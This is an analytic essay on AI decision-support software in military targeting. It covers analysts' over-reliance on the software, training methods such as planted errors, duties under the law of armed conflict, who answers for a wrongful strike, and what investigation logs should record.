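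Targeting expertise has also declined for reasons other than AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field that withered during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. As early as 2017, he could hardly find people to fill the posts. The shortage makes software that does specialists' work attractive, but it also leaves few people able to check that software.

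Over-reliance may leave the largest skill gap among people who never learned to analyse images without software. An experienced analyst who switches to software remembers what a crane lorry looks like on film, but a recruit who has only ever approved labels does not. Regular work without the software would help both, and would allow a unit to compare its results from year to year. One day a month would take about 5 per cent of a unit's working time, which is modest in peacetime, but commanders will be tempted to drop the practice in a war, when they most need the skill.

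### Judging before seeing the advice

If analysts record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer, the software cannot influence that judgement, and disagreements show which cases need another look. Suppose an analyst is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no identifications and the software in 96 per cent, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 cases, they will disagree on 132 and both be wrong on only four. A second analyst could concentrate on the 132 disagreements.

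The method has two weaknesses. The analyst and the software can make the same error if both rely on the same outdated record, as could have happened with the school in Minab. The analyst also has to do the whole task by hand, so the software saves no labour. A headquarters could use the method on a random tenth of its cases and on all those near civilians.

Neither aircraft survey shows how much answering before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance, because every participant did so. Both do show that it does not eliminate the problem. Civilians who had already answered still switched to the AI's wrong answer in 18 per cent of the rounds in which they could have switched to it or had already made the same mistake.

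### Access to the raw data

An analyst who cannot see the film cannot catch a wrong label, so every other remedy depends on access to the film. But access alone is not enough, since most of the Berlin students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This gives some reason to prefer a screen that shows the radio report beside the label and prompts the analyst to identify which building the signal came from. A fluent paragraph explaining why the vehicle must be a launcher could make the analyst less likely to check.

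### Training with planted errors

Instructors can insert known errors into the software's output and tell analysts afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. If an analyst reviews 50 labels a day and 1 per cent are wrong, a real error appears every other day on average. Planting one error a day would triple the frequency of errors and give analysts more reason to keep looking.

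Experiments on automation indirectly support planting errors in training, since people detect later failures better than the first. It is better for an officer to meet that first failure in training. But people may learn to recognise only the kinds of error that instructors think of planting. For example, practising on errors involving crane lorries will not prepare officers for an error involving a school with an old military code.

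Planted errors also let a force measure what share of the system's errors its analysts catch, which it would otherwise learn only from accidents. If analysts catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60 per cent, with a margin of roughly 14 points either way. During live operations, the system must remove every planted error before it can reach a strike list, and people could be killed if it fails to do so. Exercises and replays of old missions avoid this danger, but analysts may be more alert when they know it is an exercise.

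Kahn thinks militaries could become better than companies at managing these risks, because they can control their users' training and procedures. That advantage shrinks if the software changes too often. In 100 outputs, a system that is wrong 4 per cent of the time makes about four errors and one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time makes about ten, so analysts need a long period of use, with feedback, to learn how far to trust either. If the Pentagon makes new commercial models available within 30 days of release, as its strategy requires, analysts may have to start learning a new model's reliability before they have learned the old one's.

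### Reporting errors and near misses

An analyst who catches a wrong label prevents one mistake, but reporting it can warn everyone who uses the software. Patriot crews did not get such warnings because their training courses omitted them. The false report about the Chinese ship became public only because people spoke to CNN. A formal account of what the analyst asked, what the AI produced and who noticed the mistake would be more useful to other units than the news that the mistake nearly started a war.

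People will report their own mistakes only if it won't end their careers. Civil aviation has long used confidential reporting for this reason, and pilots who report certain unintentional violations can avoid a penalty. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a unit with many reports may simply be more honest than a unit with none.

Reporting will also tend to reveal over-reliance more often than unwarranted distrust. A strike on the wrong lorry leaves wreckage and witnesses, but an officer who rejects a correct warning about a launcher may never learn that it was correct. To find such cases, a unit would have to review a sample of the advice its officers rejected and compare it with what later turned out to be on the road.

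## Who answers for an error

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states, so no court can try a decision-support system when an officer follows its wrong recommendation and people die. Whether anyone broke that law depends mostly on what they knew and could have checked before the attack, and less on its outcome.

### The duties in attack

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack combatants and military objects but not civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat the person as one, and a similar presumption protects schools, homes and places of worship. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

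Article 57 also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. But in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) says the duty to verify is probably part of customary law, which binds all states.

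| Duty | What software can contribute | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | A label, or a score for membership of a group | Whether members of that group are lawful targets, and whether doubt remains |
| Verify | A comparison of old records with new images | Whether the evidence is sufficient, and what else the staff has time to check |
| Keep harm low | A comparison of weapons, angles and times of day | How much extra risk or delay to accept |
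| Refrain from excessive harm | An estimate of how many civilians are nearby | What the military advantage is worth |
| Call off the attack | An alert that a bus has stopped at the gate | Whether to stop |

In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) distinguish factual determinations, such as "no civilians are in this building", from legal ones, such as "this building is a lawful target". They argue that people may delegate either kind to a machine if no rule forbids it and the result meets the legal standard. On this view, extensive delegation does not by itself make an attack unlawful. Other lawyers insist that a person must always make the legal assessment.

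The two camps are closest on proportionality, which even Sari and Evans think poses severe difficulties for a machine. Software may estimate that a strike on a bridge will kill four civilians, but no measurement can establish how many hours of delay to enemy supplies would justify those deaths. According to the Asser Institute (2023), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concluded that decision-support systems cannot make such value judgements. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, adds that relying on computation may displace the judgement and make civilian harm seem normal. For example, an officer who reads "expected deaths 4, limit 5" may never consider whether destroying the bridge justifies killing four people.

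### How much checking is feasible

"Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A headquarters that plans a strike days ahead must verify its target more thoroughly than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. The law sets no figure for how certain either must be, and Sari and Evans point out that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

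Wolf treats a precaution as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose a slower calculation would halve the number of civilians a program wrongly lists. Among 1,000 listed people, the slower calculation would spare 100 civilians if one entry in five was wrong, but only five if one in 100 was. The same delay could be obligatory for a program with the higher error rate and optional for one with the lower rate. A staff can make this comparison only after measuring the error rate.

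Wolf thinks the duty to verify covers every step at which an error can lead to an attack on a civilian. These steps include choosing the features by which software recognises a target, setting the cut-off score, reviewing the nomination and finding the person. Many features are only proxies. A uniform is a good proxy for belonging to an army, but often changing phones is a weak proxy for belonging to an armed group, because a trader with unreliable handsets does that too.

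A reviewer can catch more errors by using evidence the software has not used. According to +972 Magazine, officers reviewing Lavender's list checked only that the person was male. That check would catch women listed by mistake but not men. A second program, reportedly called Where's Daddy?, then alerted officers when a listed man reached his home. It could add errors, for example if the man's brother was carrying his phone.

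The timing of the check also matters. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object that a weapon engages, so nobody can fully meet it by setting limits when they switch on an autonomous weapon. By the same reasoning, approving a person as a target a week before a strike does not verify who is in the building when the strike takes place.

### Crimes, commanders and states

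The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Carelessness usually does not meet this standard, so an officer can breach the duty to verify without committing a war crime.

Command responsibility covers a superior's failure to control others. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard is stricter on commanders than customary law, which holds superiors responsible only if they at least had information pointing to such crimes.

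Both versions of superior responsibility presuppose that a subordinate committed a crime, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained in its 2016 judgment on Radovan Karadžić, which the Case Matrix Network quotes. Software cannot commit a crime, so if the staff around it made only honest mistakes, the commander has no crime to answer for as a superior. A commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack is still directly guilty.

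States are responsible for what their armed forces do, and for most violations nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. State responsibility therefore suits errors that result from many small failures. The state must stop the violation and make reparation, but victims often have no court in which to bring a claim. If the staff took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, there may be no violation, and the victims' families may receive at most a voluntary payment.

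### One strike and five people

Fusion software scored the warehouse by the canal at 67 per cent because it counted the informant's second-hand report as a separate source. Suppose the warehouse is now an aid agency's food store, and the commander, expecting no civilians, approves a strike that kills 11 people queuing for flour.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have checked | Liability that could apply |
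|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The program sometimes counts one fact twice, which the manual mentions once | How often this changes a nomination | A claim under the contract; aiding a crime only in rare cases |
| Data owner | The record calls the building an army depot, last seen in 2018 | A recent image, or the aid agency's list of sites | Discipline; the state answers for a government agency |
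| Analyst | "Three sources, 67 per cent", with six minutes for the file | The informant's report, which mentions the radio signal | Discipline, or a military offence such as neglect of duty |
| Legal adviser | A summary describing a depot with no civilians | The age and origin of the facts in the summary | Professional or military discipline |
| Commander | The summary, the legal advice, and an audit that found one nomination in ten wrong | The site itself, by sending a drone | Discipline; state responsibility for the failure to verify; a war crime only with intent and knowledge |

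The commander is in the weakest position because they had a warning about the software and, since a warehouse cannot move, time to act on it. Sari and Evans compare relying on such output without reassurance to flipping a coin. Commanders do not have to test software themselves and may rely on the work of those who developed, tested and reviewed it, but here the audit gave the commander a reason not to rely on that work.

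The developer faces much less legal exposure. Sari and Evans find that companies have no general duty to design products that forces can use lawfully. Article 36 reviews do not cover weapons that a company develops independently of government, and this program might not count as a weapon. In Britain, aiding a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions is a crime, but a developer who leaves a known fault in a manual falls far short of that. If the company's staff run the software under military direction, the state is responsible for their conduct too.

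Wolf reads the duty to verify broadly enough to cover the choice of features and cut-offs, but this does not fully close this gap. Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide on an attack, and an engineer who wrote the scoring program two years earlier is hard to describe as having planned it. The armed force that adopted the program has to take over the duty and tell developers what its commanders will need. Sari and Evans complain that the main British directive on military AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law.

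Small changes in the facts would alter the result. If the analyst had seen the queue for flour and deleted the image to meet a quota, the analyst could be party to a war crime, and a commander who knowingly tolerated such deletions could be responsible as a superior. If the commander had expected a few civilian deaths, proportionality would apply, and the question would be whether that estimate was reasonable. If the aid agency had moved in an hour before the strike, after the target had been carefully checked, probably nobody would have broken the law.

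### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine works by rules that nobody wrote, so its makers lose some of that control, which its operator never had. When the machine does harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one can properly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon was unpredictable, or the commander if the weapon chose the target. Blaming the machine would be pointless because punishment means nothing to it. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

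With decision support, a person approves the attack, but this may not close the responsibility gap, because that person may have neither known nor controlled how the software reached its result. At the warehouse, nobody in the headquarters knew that the score counted one fact twice.

One response is to assign responsibility beforehand. An officer could sign for the system when it enters service, accept its measured error rate and answer for those errors. This works well for explaining a failure, compensating victims and correcting the software. It cannot establish criminal guilt, because signing does not give the officer the intent and knowledge that guilt requires.

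The five people can also share responsibility, each answering for their own omission. This is fairer than blaming one person, but it may lead to five mild reprimands and no change to the program. Sharing responsibility works only if someone also has the authority and the duty to fix the whole arrangement.

Bo (2025) argues that mistakes in war do not always leave gaps in accountability. The argument is persuasive for decision support. The errors at the warehouse resulted from omissions that particular people could have avoided, even though none of them understood the whole system. A reasonable mistake can still kill people and leave nobody to punish, but this was also true of attacks planned without AI.

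### Blame for the nearest operator

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that one person receives too much blame. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest a failure absorbs the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its owners. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the confused crew stalled the aircraft.

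A military example of someone made to answer for an error is the Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003. At the warehouse, that person would probably be the analyst, who had six minutes to decide and whose name is on the approval.

Amoroso and colleagues note that operators who override the software expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, but can point to the AI if they accept a bad recommendation. In Elish's cases, however, operators take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Both can happen in the same headquarters, because staff act on the blame they expect, while superiors assign it later. A force that wants honest reviews could promise not to punish officers for overriding a recommendation if they recorded a sensible reason at the time.

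### Meaningful human control over advice

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the idea of meaningful human control into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013 to distinguish real control from a perfunctory press of a button. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons for requiring such control: people can catch failures, they can answer for the result, and decisions about killing should come from moral agents.

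They extend the standard to decision support because a person can formally keep the decision and still be unable to catch failures. Their extended standard requires decision-makers to be able to judge whether the software has read its data correctly, form a considered view of its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of following it, and reject what they do not accept.

In nuclear early warning, the missile's flight time limits how long people have to respond, and checking the AI's alarm may use up the minutes the AI saved. A state that launched in response to a false alarm might plead that it honestly believed it was under attack, but lawyers have not settled whether such a mistake can excuse the use of force.

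In Gaza, by contrast, the reported shortage of time came from superiors. An anonymous source told +972 that the work was "like a factory" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. This kind of shortage is easier to fix than one caused by an incoming missile, because a commander can lower a quota.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the rule on precautions. They also argue that with an error rate of about 10 per cent, Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to attack people it had no right to attack. The arithmetic supports this for a whole campaign. If reviewers caught no errors, the chance that 100 such targets were all correct would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. But an officer approving a single strike would have had a 90 per cent chance of being right, so the argument is stronger against whoever set the policy than against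 that officer.

Who answers for an error also depends on disputed facts. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, maintains that Israel confines AI to gathering intelligence and that legal advisers later review the facts and the law. If that review is thorough, the list's error rate can't be taken as the error rate of the strikes.

Amoroso and colleagues propose putting their standard into practice through software that slows people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism about the AI's output. They would prefer a treaty but would accept national military manuals.

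Critics call meaningful human control vague, and the extension is open to the same complaint. A major cannot work out from the term "well-informed" whether six minutes is enough. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Linda Eggert, who finds problems in how the popular notion of meaningful human control treats legal compliance, dignity and responsibility. A force could make the standard more precise by requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors before it uses a system for attacks.

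Some may find it too strict to require a person to check every inference. Sari and Evans note that reviewing every output by hand slows targeting to human speed and removes much of the reason for buying the software. The requirement would also rule out using an opaque system against an incoming missile. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, think that people of good character and trained judgement can use such systems responsibly with only a minimal understanding of how they function. They also treat judgement as a finite resource, which is a good reason to save it for difficult cases. But an analyst of good character could still be unaware that two of three sources were the same.

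The extended standard is most useful for planned attacks on fixed sites, where staff can make time to apply it. The warehouse strike does not meet the standard, because the analyst had only a summary and a score and could not judge from them how the software had interpreted the evidence.

### When approval lends false legitimacy

Dorsey and Bo dispute the assumption that decision support is harmless because it only assists people. Using the reports from Gaza, they argue that these systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and that speed, system errors and human bias can distort oversight and accountability. The danger is greatest when officials cite the human's presence as the reason not to regulate the software.

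Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that placing a human at the end of the process gives only the appearance of control. She proposes examining human choices from development and testing to review after use. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft goes further and accuses the people in the loop in Gaza of "laundering" algorithmic decisions.

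Wilson and colleagues call the general practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They cite Ben Green's finding that policies requiring human oversight can let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. They also cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the person and improve it where the AI was not. These results count against assuming that a reviewer always makes a system safer, though the studies were not about targeting and accuracy is not the only reason to keep a person involved.

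The charge should not apply to every quick approval, since officers may need little discussion to approve a strike on a tank in a moving column. Rejection rates are a fairer test than speed. Suppose an independent audit finds that 4 per cent of nominations are wrong, and the officers reject 1 per cent. Even if every rejection was correct, they approved at least three-quarters of the wrong nominations. An armed force that knew this and still cited human approval as its safeguard would deserve the charge.

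### What logs and investigations need to record

A log that reads "approved, 14:06, Major K." identifies someone to blame but does not explain the error. To investigate the warehouse strike properly, an inquiry would need:

- the version of the software, the cut-off score and the name of whoever set it
- the source and date of each fact, and any link between sources
- what appeared on each person's screen, as well as what the system held
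- how long each person had, what else they were doing and what reasons they gave
- any warning, alternative or contrary report that the software filtered out
- what the legal adviser asked, and what the strike actually hit

If the system uses a language model, the log must keep the exact text the officer read, because the same question may produce a different answer next week. The force should also keep the version of the software used at the time, so that investigators can rerun the case with one fact changed. For example, if removing an informant's duplicate report drops a warehouse below the cut-off, they have found one cause of the error.

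To judge fairly the analyst who approved the file, investigators could give it to ten analysts who do not know the outcome, along with 49 other files and the same six-minute limit. If nine approve it, punishing the original analyst will do little to prevent the next error, and the inquiry should examine the display, the workload and the commander who set the pace. The original analyst has more to explain if nine reject it.

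The unit under investigation should not be able to edit the log, and investigators need access to the company's test results as well as the military's files. Forces should also make regular audits compulsory, because a commander who orders one voluntarily creates evidence of having known the error rate. Without an audit, the commander can more easily plead ignorance after a strike.
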